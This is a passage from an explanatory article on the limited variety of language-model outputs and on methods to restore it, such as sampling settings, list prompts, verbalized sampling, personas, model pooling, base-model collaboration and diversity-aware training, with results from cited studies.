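| Temperature | Common answer | Less common answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| 2 | 70% | 22% | 7% |

Raising the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the answers, but it makes the rare answer more likely. In ten draws, the rare answer appears at least once about 10% of the time at temperature 1 and 33% of the time at 1.5.

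Real answers can run to hundreds of tokens, and a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands, most of which make no sense at any given point. Each of these is very unlikely, but a higher temperature multiplies the smallest probabilities by the largest factor. Imagine that at each step one token fits and 1,000 don't, and that each of the 1,000 has a probability of one in a million:

| Temperature | Chance of a bad token at each step | Chance that a 100-token answer has none |
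|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 9.1% | 0.007% |

The temperature that gave the rare answer a useful boost in the three-answer example would ruin practically every paragraph here.

Terwiesch and colleagues found that raising GPT-4o's temperature made its product ideas more diverse, but still less diverse than students' ideas. They had it write ideas in lists of 100 and scored diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity. GPT-4o scored 0.618 at temperature 0 and 0.679 at temperature 1, compared with 0.773 for the students. Above 1, the output often became unstable, and even at 1 it was occasionally nonsense. GPT-4o also scored 0.679 with its default settings, so users who haven't changed them already get the higher diversity.

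Temperature does even less when one answer strongly dominates. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama 3.3 70B 300 times, in separate calls, for one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, it gave Chicago's O'Hare airport every time. At 1, it gave O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago's other airport, Midway, 3%. If each airport were a single token, the temperature formula would still give O'Hare about 91% of the time at 1.5.

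No sampling setting changes the model's learned weights, which *PRISM* (2026) names as one source of the lost variety.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

The top-p and min-p settings remove the least likely tokens before the draw. Top-p ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group whose total reaches p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. With either setting, the software then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

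Top-p and min-p can keep very different sets of tokens. If one good token has a probability of 90% and 10,000 poor ones share the other 10% equally, a top-p of 0.95 keeps 5,000 of the poor ones. A min-p of 0.1 sets the threshold at 9%, a tenth of the top token's probability, so it keeps only the good token. If 50 equally good words could open a story, each with a probability of 2%, a top-p of 0.9 arbitrarily discards five of them, while the same min-p keeps all 50.

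Both rules only remove tokens, so on their own they reduce variety, but they may make a higher temperature usable. Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p in 2024 to produce text that is both creative and coherent. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites a critical analysis of min-p by Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025).

A fair test would have to tune each rule equally, since a rule tried at more settings has more chances to score well. It would also have to compare variety at equal quality, because errors can raise a diversity score. Even if min-p's supporters are right, the rule can't add much variety to an answer like the Indianapolis one, where the model puts almost all its probability on one sensible choice.

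People who run an open model themselves can change all three settings, but the provider of a commercial model decides which ones its customers can change. The options can differ between models from the same company, so a process that relies on a high temperature may stop working after an upgrade.

### One answer per session, or a list?

GPT-4o's ideas still varied at temperature 0 (a score of 0.618), even though the model always takes the most likely token at that setting, because it wrote them in lists. Each idea came after the previous ones in the same text, so the model moved on to something else without random sampling.

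When Terwiesch and colleagues instead had GPT-4o write one idea per session, the diversity score fell from 0.679 for lists to 0.452. Separate sessions, presumably at the default temperature, therefore gave less varied ideas than lists written with no randomness. They also scored lower than the original GPT-4's lists (0.585).

Asking for a list helps because the model computes each token's probability from all the text so far, including its earlier answers. In separate sessions, every answer comes from the same distribution. In the café example, "The Daily Grind" has a 90% chance every time, and five sessions produce about 1.5 different names on average. Once a list includes that name, the request calls for a different one. If the model never repeats itself, the other ten names then share all the probability, at 10% each, and a list of five contains five different names.

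The same pattern appears in Terwiesch and colleagues' reanalysis of data from Boussioux and colleagues' study of circular-economy ideas. Either GPT-4 answered the same prompt in separate runs, or a person asked it for a different idea after each answer in one conversation. With the plain prompt, the problems it proposed had an average similarity of 0.582 in separate runs and 0.465 in the conversation. The conversation also produced less similar ideas in the other five comparisons, though the gap was smaller for solutions.

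Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared the two approaches on a much wider range of requests. They took prompts from real users' chats and collected 50 answers to each from 18 open models. Each response had to contain one answer, two different answers, or as many as the model could give.

A classifier removed answers that meant the same as an earlier one, and a reward model scored quality from 1 to 10. The researchers then added up the quality of the different answers and divided by the total for 50 different answers of top quality. They call the result diversity coverage. The table gives averages for a model picked at random for each prompt, except in the last column:

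| Request | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage | Diversity coverage, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Two different answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% | 23.8% |

Asking a typical model for all its answers at once doubled the number of different answers it gave. The gain was smaller for the best model, which already gave about 32 different answers when asked for one at a time.

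### Where lists fall short

Quality fell as variety rose, and it fell further towards the end of each list. Liu and colleagues also found that the answers got shorter. On a second set of prompts, answers from the longest lists were about a third as long as those given one at a time. Brevity may explain some of the quality drop, since a reward model can score a one-line joke lower than a developed one. Either way, a list is better suited to someone who will pick out a promising idea and develop it separately than to someone who wants one good poem.

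Models also stop early when asked for every answer they can give. Liu and colleagues tested five commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and got only about seven to nine answers per response. Collecting 50 answers therefore took six to eight separate responses. Each was generated without access to the others, so many answers were repeated, and only 24 to 28 of the 50 were distinct.

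Asking for a specific number of ideas can produce longer lists. Terwiesch and colleagues got batches of 100 from GPT-4o this way. With a more complicated prompt, they had to work in steps of ten because the model didn't always follow every instruction for a larger set. They kept the earlier ideas in the conversation so that the model didn't start afresh at each step. Lingo and Chhajer's method for training data has a similar effect because it puts a selection of earlier items into each new prompt.

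A long list of answers can still repeat one theme. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its product ideas in batches of 100, as the other models did, but a disproportionate number were desk organisers, and its diversity score was only 0.495.

Adding more lists helps, but slowly. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the cosine distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest idea in a growing pool from GPT-4o. As the pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell by only an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478. They point out that the decline showed no sign of levelling off, which is encouraging when ideas cost almost nothing. But the distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell even less, from 0.762 to 0.711.

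Average similarity is a poor way to monitor a growing pool like this. Twenty identical copies of a list of 100 ideas would have 99% of the diversity score of a single copy, because each idea would have only 19 duplicates among the 1,999 others. Counting the different ideas would show that there were still only 100.

Lists are also unsuitable when the answers should be independent. If a model simulates five voters in one response, the fifth voter's opinion depends on the other four, and the model may spread the opinions out simply because it is writing a list. A list of different answers also doesn't show how common each one is, which surveys are often meant to measure.

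### Asking for probabilities as well

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed a prompt that asks for those proportions directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it with jokes about coffee:

1. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and a probability for each.
2. The model writes the five jokes with their probabilities, such as 0.35 for one joke and 0.25 for another.
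3. A program picks one joke at random according to the stated probabilities. If these don't add up to 1, it can first divide each by their total.
4. For another joke, the program can draw from the same list again or request a new one.

Someone who wants five jokes can keep the whole list instead of drawing one joke from it. Drawing one is useful when each user should get a single joke but different users should get different ones, or when the proportions of different answers matter.

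Zhang and colleagues blame mode collapse mainly on people's preference for familiar text, one of the proposed causes discussed earlier. A model that always gives the same joke when asked for one may still be able to produce many others when asked for a set of jokes with probabilities. This method needs no extra training and no access to sampling settings, so it works in an ordinary chat window.

In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues reported that their method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting, which asks for a single answer. They also reported better results in simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and synthetic data, without harm to factual accuracy or safety. But the gain over direct prompting includes any effect of asking for several answers at once. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a plain request for all answers doubled the number of different answers.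 The two studies measured diversity differently, but the similar size of the gains suggests that asking for several answers may account for much of the benefit.

Liu and colleagues also tested this more directly in April 2026, by comparing a plain list with a list that included probabilities. They put the instruction either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. The system prompt used Zhang and colleagues' original wording for the version with probabilities. The table gives diversity coverage on open-ended questions after 200 answers:

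| Model | Place of the instruction | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | User's message | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | System prompt | 16.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama 8B | User's message | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 8B | System prompt | 24.6% | 25.5% |

Asking for probabilities raised coverage by less than one percentage point when the request was in the system prompt and lowered it when the request was in the user's message, with a clear drop for GPT-4o. Asking for a plain list in the user's message gave the highest coverage for both models.

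Asking for probabilities helped the Llama model more on simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America. With the instruction in the system prompt, it raised the model's coverage after 50 answers from 72% to 79%. GPT-4o's coverage hardly changed with the instruction in the system prompt, and fell from 90% to 84% with it in the user's message. The test covered only two models, neither recent, so probabilities might help newer models more. For now, asking for a plain list is simpler for someone who only wants different answers.

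Verbalized sampling looks far better in Huang and colleagues' October 2026 experiment. Llama 3.3 70B had named only one or two destinations in 300 separate calls. When the researchers asked it to spread probabilities over a list of 300 airports, it named 34 or 35. That distribution was as varied as an even split among 16 to 19 destinations, compared with about 1.1 for the single choices at temperature 1.

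The paper says a single response covered all 34 or 35 destinations, but according to the notes to its results, that figure combines 18 to 20 responses. In the main experiment, one response covered 19 destinations and twenty together covered 32. That is still a large improvement on asking for one destination 300 times. The paper did not test asking for a plain list of destinations, so the result mostly confirms that asking for many answers at once works better than asking for one repeatedly.

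### Do the stated probabilities mean anything?

A stated probability of 20% for an answer could be a prediction that the model would give that answer 20% of the time. On this reading, Llama's figures were badly wrong. At a temperature of 0.2, it gave its top five destinations a combined probability of 58%, but when it had to choose one, it chose O'Hare every time. The stated probabilities and the actual choices were 0.64 apart on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

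The figure could instead estimate how often real people would give the answer, which is what someone simulating travellers needs. Huang and colleagues compared models with one another but didn't check the probabilities against real travel. Each model's most likely destinations usually stabilised after a few responses, so the figures were not random. But different models disagreed widely. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters gave distributions between 0.36 and 0.50 apart on a scale that ends at 0.69, and they had the same top five in fewer than 13% of cases. At most one of these conflicting distributions can match the real one. Changing the traveller's description or the season generally made less difference than switching models.

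Some evidence favours stated probabilities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites research by Meister and colleagues in which models predicted the spread of a population's opinions better when they stated it in words than when researchers read it from the token probabilities. This suggests that a pollster could get better results by asking a model for a distribution than by running hundreds of simulated interviews, but would still need real answers to check it against.

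Jhang's own experiment tested whether the weights a model attaches to its answers carry information. In 15 setups, including recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each model estimated how likely a statement was, then estimated again after a new piece of evidence for or against it. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In one version, the model gave five estimates with a weight for each. In 14 of the 15 setups, the weighted average moved further in the right direction than a simple average of the same five estimates, so the weights carried some information.

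Asking for five weighted estimates also made answers of 0% or 100% less common than asking for a single estimate, but the weighted average usually responded less to the new evidence. However, these estimates are probabilities that a statement is true, which a model could judge sensibly without knowing how often people tell a particular joke.

Jhang also reviews known faults in the confidence levels that models state. These levels tend to be multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and when a model gives several possible answers, their probabilities often add up to more than 1. Rescaling the probabilities corrects the total but doesn't improve the underlying estimates.

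The percentages a model assigns to long texts can't be literal probabilities. If each token in a 500-token story had a 90% chance, the probability of that exact story would be about 1 in 10²³. A model that labels the story "5%" can at most be rating how typical that kind of story is.

This may explain a failure that Chen and Kumar (2026) describe in *Synonymix*. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b to write life stories for simulated people, based on details from an American social survey. The facts differed from story to story, but the style was very similar, and details such as a fluorescent lamp and a kitchen floor recurred. When they used verbalized sampling to ask for unlikely stories, the same details still appeared. They didn't measure how often, so this is an observation and not a controlled test. An unusual plot can make a story unlikely as a whole even if the model fills every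 scene with its usual details, so giving the whole story a single probability doesn't steer the model away from them.

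## Can different prompts or several models restore variety?

Changing the prompt can change the model's most likely answer, whereas rerunning the same prompt or raising the temperature does not. An owner who asks only for a café name will usually get "The Daily Grind". If the owner adds that the building used to be a fire station, the model will probably suggest a name related to fire engines, though that name may be just as predictable.

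Suppose the owner uses 20 prompts equally often. As with the Vendi score, the exponential of the entropy gives the number of effectively different answers, and it splits into two factors:

different answers overall = different answers to a typical prompt × M.

For 20 prompts, M is 1 if every prompt has the same distribution of answers and 20 if no two prompts share an answer. The café model gives effectively 1.7 names per prompt, so 20 prompts with no names in common would give about 35. Twenty rewordings of the same request might still give only about 1.7.

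### Personas, constraints and sonnets

Terwiesch and colleagues tested several ways of changing GPT-4o's prompt. For each of three methods, they ran 20 sessions with a different text added to the prompt, generated 100 product ideas per session, and drew 100 ideas at random from the 2,000. The added text was a student persona (such as a nursing student who works night shifts), a design constraint (such as folding flat to fit in an envelope) or a Shakespeare sonnet. Personas and constraints work much like the attribute tables that developers use for training data.

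Three other methods worked on drafts or existing ideas:

- GPT-4o drafted ten ideas, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then wrote full descriptions. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before its final answer.
- GPT-4o received 100 student ideas and proposed a different product to solve the same problem as each one.
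- GPT-4o took 100 existing ideas and made each one bolder, twice.

The diversity score is again one minus the average cosine similarity:

| Source of ideas | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, problems from student ideas | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, random constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, drafting and revising | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, random sonnets | 0.686 |
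| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, made bolder twice | 0.575 |

Personas closed 83% of the gap between the plain prompt and the students, constraints closed 60%, and sonnets closed 7%. A sonnet has nothing to do with product design, so it probably does little to change which products the model suggests most often. By contrast, Murthy and colleagues found that unrelated text increased diversity more than personas did in their colour and similarity tasks, but they used much smaller models and very different questions.

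Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the products ended up with similar features, particularly scents. Models have typical ways of making an idea bolder, so making the same request for 100 different ideas can make them more alike. The drafting method also asked for bolder ideas, but GPT-4o had to compare ten of them with one another, which may explain why it didn't have the same effect.

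Starting from students' problems worked well, but a company would have to collect the problems first. Random personas scored slightly higher and need no human ideas.

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether stranger personas and constraints would work better. This table shows how much higher the average similarity was than for the students' ideas, so lower numbers are better:

| Personas | Extra similarity | Constraints | Extra similarity |
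|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical business students | 0.088 | Mild (more than one colour) | 0.053 |
| Wealthy professionals | 0.048 | Practical (stackable) | 0.082 |
| Varied students | 0.029 | Demanding (edible or food-safe) | 0.044 |
| Unusual people (a falconer) | 0.037 | Extreme but possible (fits inside a walnut shell) | 0.018 |
| Outlandish characters (a sentient cloud) | 0.055 | Impossible (runs on happiness) | 0.040 |

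The gaps for varied students and demanding constraints are larger than in the first table, at least partly because the students' ideas scored 0.779 in this comparison. Using twenty business students with almost the same background helped very little because their prompts were nearly identical. Stranger prompts helped only up to a point. On a two-dimensional map, they moved GPT-4o's ideas further from the students' ideas, but the new ideas still clustered together.

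Personas don't always help. In the circular-economy data from Boussioux and colleagues, random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike in all four comparisons. For example, the average similarity of the problems it proposed in separate runs rose from 0.582 to 0.642. Each set had only 30 ideas and came from an older model, but the result is a reason to test a set of personas before relying on it.

Terwiesch and colleagues report no buyer ratings for the ideas from these prompts. A product that fits inside a walnut shell, for example, may differ from the other ideas without appealing to buyers.

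### Where a session starts and how it narrows

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why some prompts work better than others, based on two separate problems. The first is that every new session with a model starts from the same pooled knowledge, whereas a birdwatcher and a software engineer start brainstorming from different places because they know different things. The second is fixation, in which early ideas shape later ones. It affects people too, and a model is prone to it because it computes each new token from the text so far.

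In the first experiment, 99 people each proposed ten fitness products, one at a time. GPT-4o did the same in 99 sessions with no persona, 99 with the personas of well-known people in the fitness business, and 99 with ordinary personas drawn at random from a public dataset, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

Deng and colleagues measured variety with categories instead of embeddings. A model labelled each product with one of nine fitness goals, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms, which allows 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations, and GPT-4o's ideas covered 89 without a persona. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased GPT-4o's count to only 97, while the famous personas increased it to 164 and the ordinary ones to 208.

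The first idea in each session shows where the session started, before fixation can have any effect. In random groups of ten, people's first ideas covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories. GPT-4o's covered 8.7 with no persona and 14.1 with ordinary personas. Ordinary personas therefore almost completely solved the first problem.

But ordinary personas made fixation slightly worse. People and plain GPT-4o both added about 1.02 new categories with each further idea, while GPT-4o with ordinary personas added 0.88. The persona stays in the conversation, so it influences the tenth idea as well as the first.

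In the second experiment, GPT-4o wrote ten short titles, revised them to be more distinct, and then expanded them. This procedure, intended to reduce fixation, increased the rate from 1.02 to 1.35 without personas and from 0.88 to 1.07 with ordinary personas. A similar procedure made no significant difference for people.

The combination of ordinary personas and revision gave the most variety, and it did so for newer models too. This table gives the number of category combinations among up to 990 ideas, compared with 208 for people:

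| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Revision only | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Famous personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and revision | 264 | 274 | 263 |

The plain prompt gave less variety with both newer models than with GPT-4o. Ten first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 4.2 categories on average, and the minimum possible is three. Personas may therefore be more necessary with a better model, though whether they are famous or ordinary matters less.

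The experiments give stronger evidence that the prompts work than for the explanation of why they work. In the revision condition, GPT-4o wrote all ten ideas together, but in the plain condition it wrote them one at a time. When Deng and colleagues used revision with one idea at a time, it added less to the effect of personas, so some of the benefit probably came from writing a list. The comparison with people is also uneven because, according to the paper, GPT-4o had to make its ideas different from one another, while people had to make each idea different from their own first version of it.

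Whether the best prompt produces more varied ideas than people depends on the measure. Deng and colleagues argue that embeddings exaggerate human variety because people word similar ideas differently. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of 0.37, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71. On one of the two embedding measures they tried, people had the most varied ideas, scoring 11.6 compared with 10.1 for GPT-4o's best prompt. However, Terwiesch and colleagues found that most of the gap between students and the original GPT-4 remained after a model reworded all the ideas in one style. On both kinds of measure, personas with revision produce far more variety than a plain prompt. Neither kind measures whether the extra ideas are any good, which Deng and colleagues leave as an open question.

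### Do several models give more variety than one?

Different models could also have different favourites, so a company might ask several of them. Terwiesch and colleagues mixed 25 ideas from each of four models, all given the plain prompt:

| Source | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Pool of four models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
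| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |

They conclude that pooling works extremely well, because the difference between the pool and the students was not statistically significant. But the pool scored only 0.007 higher than GPT-4 Turbo alone, and their confidence intervals overlap, so the pool may be no better than its best member.

The scores can also be used to calculate how far apart different models' ideas were. A pool of 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs, 1,200 from the same model and 3,750 from different models. The four models' own scores average 0.736, so for the pool to reach 0.763, the distance between ideas from different models must average about 0.772. Two ideas from different companies' models were therefore about as far apart as two students' ideas, but only slightly further apart than two ideas from one model.

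Pooling mainly protects a company from choosing one of the less varied models. A company that picked one of the four models at random would get 0.736 on average, and might get 0.682. It could instead test the models and use the most varied one, but it would have to repeat the test whenever the models changed.

Other evidence suggests that pooling models is much less useful. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* describes *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. The 1,250 answers formed only two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Models from different companies also shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began ads for iPhone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

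Both results can be true because the tasks were different. The choice of model works like the choice of prompt in the formula above. Using four models can at most quadruple the number of different answers, and only if the models have no answers in common. Time has a few familiar metaphors, and models that learned from similar text are likely to favour the same ones. A cheap product for students could be almost anything, so models have more room to differ.

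The format of the request also matters. Terwiesch and colleagues had each model write lists of 100 ideas, so most of the ideas came after the model had already given its most likely ones. The 50 metaphors from each model were separate answers, which favours the model's most likely response each time. Two owners who each ask a different chatbot for one café name are closer to the metaphor experiment, so they may get the same name even though they use different vendors.

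The causes of the overlap between different companies' models are unclear. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources, training on other models' output and similar post-training methods. They also warn that mixing models may not make training data more varied. If one model was trained on another's text, a developer who combines output from both is partly collecting the same answers twice.

### Choosing a model for each request

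A pool uses the same models for every request, even models that handle that request badly. Liu and colleagues instead trained a router, a program that reads a request and predicts which model will answer it best. They again judged the answers by diversity coverage, which measures both variety and quality.

None of the 18 open models tested was best for every request. On 30% of requests from real users, no model beat the next best by the 5% required for a clear lead, and more than five models each had a clear lead on at least 5% of requests. Always picking the best model for each request would give a diversity coverage of 33.0%, compared with 23.8% for the best single model.

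To build the router, Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers from every model to each training request and recorded which model scored highest. They then trained a small neural network for each model to estimate the chance that that model would be the best choice. In the most successful version, the network's input was the model's internal representation of the request. The router sends each new request to the model with the highest of the 18 estimates.

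| Method | Diversity coverage, real users' requests |
|---|---|
| Random model for each request | 18.1% |
| Best single model | 23.8% |
| Best two models, 25 answers each | 23.8% |
| Router, one model | 26.3% |
| Router, two models | 26.7% |
| Perfect choice of one model | 33.0% |

Always splitting the work between the same two models did not help, which is more evidence against simple pooling. The router achieved about 27% of the gain available from choosing perfectly. It gave fewer different answers than the best single model (38.1 compared with 42.6 out of 50), but its answers were better. The best single model had only a billion parameters and did well by producing many mediocre answers.

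On a second set of requests, unlike those in its training data, this router did not do significantly better than the best single model when it chose one model. When it chose two, it did better than a fixed pair (42.2% compared with 38.3%). A router trained on requests for all possible answers also worked badly when the prompt asked for one answer at a time.

Answering through the router took two to three times as long as using the best single model, mainly because it often chose larger models. A service with many users and several models already running could benefit from a router. For one company with one brainstorming task, it would be simpler to try a few models and compare their ideas.

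### More ideas, and more to sort

A company can generate more ideas with a model at almost no cost, but the pool of 1,000 GPT-4o ideas described earlier came only a little closer to the students' ideas than a pool of 100 did. If another tenfold increase brought the same reduction, the average distance would fall from 0.478 to about 0.41. Terwiesch and colleagues describe the coverage of the 1,000 ideas as almost at the human level, but the experiment has no human benchmark because it didn't measure how close a second group of students would come to the first group's ideas.

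Some student ideas were still very different from anything in the larger pool. Stranger prompts might not produce them either, because those prompts moved GPT-4o towards kinds of ideas that the students had hardly explored. Missing an idea isn't always a loss, since the student ideas least similar to the original GPT-4's ideas were less appealing on average. But a company can't tell which of the missing ideas were good.

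Sorting ideas costs much more than generating them. To rate 400 ideas about 20 times each, Terwiesch and colleagues needed 200 people, who each rated about 40. At that ratio, 1,000 ideas would need 500 people, while Lingo and Chhajer generated 1,000 items for about 50 cents.

Collecting fewer ratings per idea saves money but makes it harder to find the best one. In Terwiesch and colleagues' data, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 26 points even after allowing for differences between ideas and between raters. If each idea gets four ratings, a mediocre one can easily come first by luck.

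Here is what that noise would do to a model whose ideas have an average quality of 46 and a standard deviation of 7, as in the earlier example. The calculation assumes that quality and rating errors follow bell curves and that the company develops the idea with the highest average rating:

| Ideas | Ratings per idea | Total ratings | Expected true quality of the chosen idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 61.1 |
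| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 60.7 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 56.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 63.3 |

If the company has 4,000 ratings, it would do better with 100 ideas than with 1,000. Paying for five times as many ratings would make the larger pool worthwhile, but would add only about two points to the quality of the chosen idea.

Sorting the ideas in stages would reduce the work of evaluating them. A program can remove near-duplicates, a few people can discard the obviously bad ideas, and the company can use most of its ratings on the ideas that remain. A model might do some of the judging too, although Terwiesch and colleagues leave open how well models select ideas. Personas and constraints have the advantage that they can make a set of 100 ideas more varied without adding more to read.

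## Would a differently trained model do better?

Varied prompts and pools of models only work around an assistant's limited variety, and someone has to set them up for each task. A developer who can run models with downloadable weights can also use a base model, an earlier checkpoint, a base model and an assistant together, or a model trained to stay varied. Base models give more varied but much worse answers. Training for both variety and quality looks more promising, though researchers have tested it only on fairly small models.

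### What base models do well

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions on tasks that reward unpredictability. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions gave 7 far too often, and Meta's Instruct version gave it most of the time. The base model also favoured 7, but its answers were much closer to an even spread.

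Asking for ten numbers in one response made the overall counts of each number more even, but the post-trained versions repeated numbers too rarely. Ten random draws contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. Every post-trained version most often produced sequences with no repeats, while the base model most often produced sequences with three.

West and Potts then had the models play two games against a program that could read their probabilities and counter the most likely move. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter versions. Tülu is the same base model, post-trained by another team.

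| Player | Hide-and-seek, rounds won | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 86% | 0 points |
| Base model | 76% | −15 points |
| Tülu, SFT only | 53% | −21 points |
| Tülu, full post-training | 33% | −34 points |
| Llama Instruct | 31% | −50 points |

An ordinary random number generator would do better than a base model at both games, so these results don't make a base model a good source of randomness. They matter more for tasks such as bargaining, where an opponent could exploit a predictable agent but a program can't simply pick a move at random.

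Poetry is closer to the kind of task for which people want a varied model. For each of four topics, raters compared 15 short poems, five from the base model and five from each of two assistants. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, which would happen only about once in 80 tries if the three models were equally original. But it never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote the best-liked one on only one topic. Its poems also had the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. A publisher looking for one striking poem might accept the lower ratings, but a greetings card company probably wouldn't.

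### What they do badly

The loss of quality is easier to see on ordinary requests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, drew ten answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts from real chats. The Llama 3 8B base model gave 8.1 different answers on average, and its Instruct version gave 2.6. But the base model's answers received an average score of 1.28 from a reward model, compared with 7.62 for the Instruct version's. Reward models may score unusual answers too low, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

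The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept about 93% of the base model's variety. But their accuracy on school mathematics was 50–61%, far below Think's 93%. Karouzos and colleagues found that these versions also followed only 49% of checkable instructions, compared with Think's 79%.

Some RL-Zero versions did worse at mathematics than the base model, so they may have stayed varied largely because training changed them so little. Majority voting over 16 answers raised their mathematics scores by 22–26%. Even if those are percentage points, the best version would reach at most 87%, still below Think's score with one answer.

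The versions also kept different amounts of variety depending on the reward used to train them. The version trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while the programming versions kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that narrower rewards, such as a pass or fail on a program's tests, remove more variety. The pattern is tentative because each type of reward was used to train only one or two versions.

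### Stopping training early

An earlier checkpoint can be a better compromise, depending on which training stage caused the loss of variety. Olmo 3 Instruct lost almost half of its remaining variety after SFT, so its SFT checkpoint is more varied than the finished model. Olmo 3 Think's loss came during SFT, so its SFT checkpoint is no more varied than the finished model.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gradual loss in fiction. The researchers had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue the openings of *New Yorker* stories. Human writers tend to stay on a subject for a while and then jump to another, so the researchers measured how uneven this movement was. The base model's continuations were 8% less uneven than the human ones. The gap grew to 15% after SFT and 22% after DPO, then stayed there after the final reinforcement learning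 stage.

This measures variety within a single story, not between answers to the same prompt. The base model received only the story's opening, while the later checkpoints received instructions in a chat format, which may explain part of the first drop. A developer can use an earlier checkpoint only if the model's creators have published it.

### Combining a base model with an assistant

A developer can run a base model and an assistant together and switch between them during an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues call their version BACo. A small program called a router decides which model writes each word. Under one rule, the base model writes the word if the probability of its most likely next token is below a chosen threshold, because many continuations are then plausible. Otherwise the assistant writes it. Under another rule, the assistant writes words such as "and" and "if", which keeps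 the sentences coherent.

For a café name, the base model might give its most likely first word a probability of only 10%, so the router would use the base model for that word. If the word were "Daily", the base model might then give "Grind" a probability of 90%, and the router would switch to the assistant. The base model therefore supplies variety where several words are plausible. Raising the threshold makes the router use the base model for more words, which increases variety and lowers quality.

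Wang and colleagues tested BACo on instructions, dialogue and stories with two pairs of small models. On a combined measure of diversity and quality, their best router did 21.3% better than the strongest alternative that needed no training. Human ratings also supported the result. The main practical drawback is that both models have to be loaded at once.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes conformative decoding, which averages the token probabilities of the assistant and the base model instead of switching between them. Suppose each café name is a single token. The assistant gives "The Daily Grind" 90% and ten other names 1% each, while the base model gives all eleven equal probability. An equal mixture gives "The Daily Grind" about 50% and each of the others about 5%. The effective number of different names, calculated with the entropy measure behind the Vendi score, rises from 1.7 for the assistant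 alone to 6.4 for the mixture.

Conformative decoding mixes in the base model's probabilities only for tokens that pass the assistant's cut-off for unlikely ones. With a top-p of 0.9, "The Daily Grind" would be the only name left, and mixing would change nothing. The cut-off keeps out much of the base model's nonsense, but it also limits how much variety the base model can add. The method still increased diversity for every model tested except Llama 3.1 8B.

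### Rewarding rare but good answers

The other approach is to change the training. Ordinary DPO learns from pairs of answers, often the one with the highest reward and the one with the lowest. If "The Daily Grind" scores slightly above its rivals, it becomes the preferred answer every time. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept DPO's training formula but changed how the pairs are chosen. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

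1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A program puts the answers near the top of the range of scores in one group and those near the bottom in another.
3. The rarest answer in the top group becomes the preferred example.
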